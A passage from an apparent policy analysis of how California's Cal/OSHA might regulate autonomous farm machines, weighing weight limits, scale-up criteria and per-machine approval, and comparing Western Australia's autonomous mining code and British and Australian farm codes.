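The plan also needs criteria for raising the weight limit. Vougloukas complained that Monarch's variance had no clear criteria for moving to a larger scale, and a weight limit could have the same flaw. The board could state in advance, for example, that the limit would rise to 1,000 pounds after 100,000 hours with a missed-detection rate below a set level. Otherwise, small robots could run safely for ten years without bringing tractors any closer to permission. With such criteria, the first option is the best of the four, because it is the only one that could produce a lot of evidence about people while limiting the harm from mistakes.

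Requiring approval for every machine would give the state more control, but Miiller warned that hundreds of applications could overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Manufacturers also change their software often, so the agency would have to decide which updates need a new approval.

### Codes elsewhere

Western Australia has never required mines to prove that driverless trucks are safe before using them. Its code of practice for autonomous mining leaves each mine to assess its own risks and control who enters the area, and the law requires mines to report serious incidents. Investigators learned from these reports about trucks that slid on wet ramps or restarted beside people. California could adopt the same reporting requirement, but it couldn't directly apply the rest of the arrangement to a vineyard at harvest, because the arrangement relies on a mine's ability to keep outsiders away.

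Britain has a farm code, the British Standards Institution's BS 8646, and Australian grain growers and machinery suppliers have drawn up another. Both are guidance for farms that already run autonomous machines, and neither can require a farm to report near misses or hours worked. Both countries could therefore build up far more driverless hours than California without anyone knowing their accident rates.
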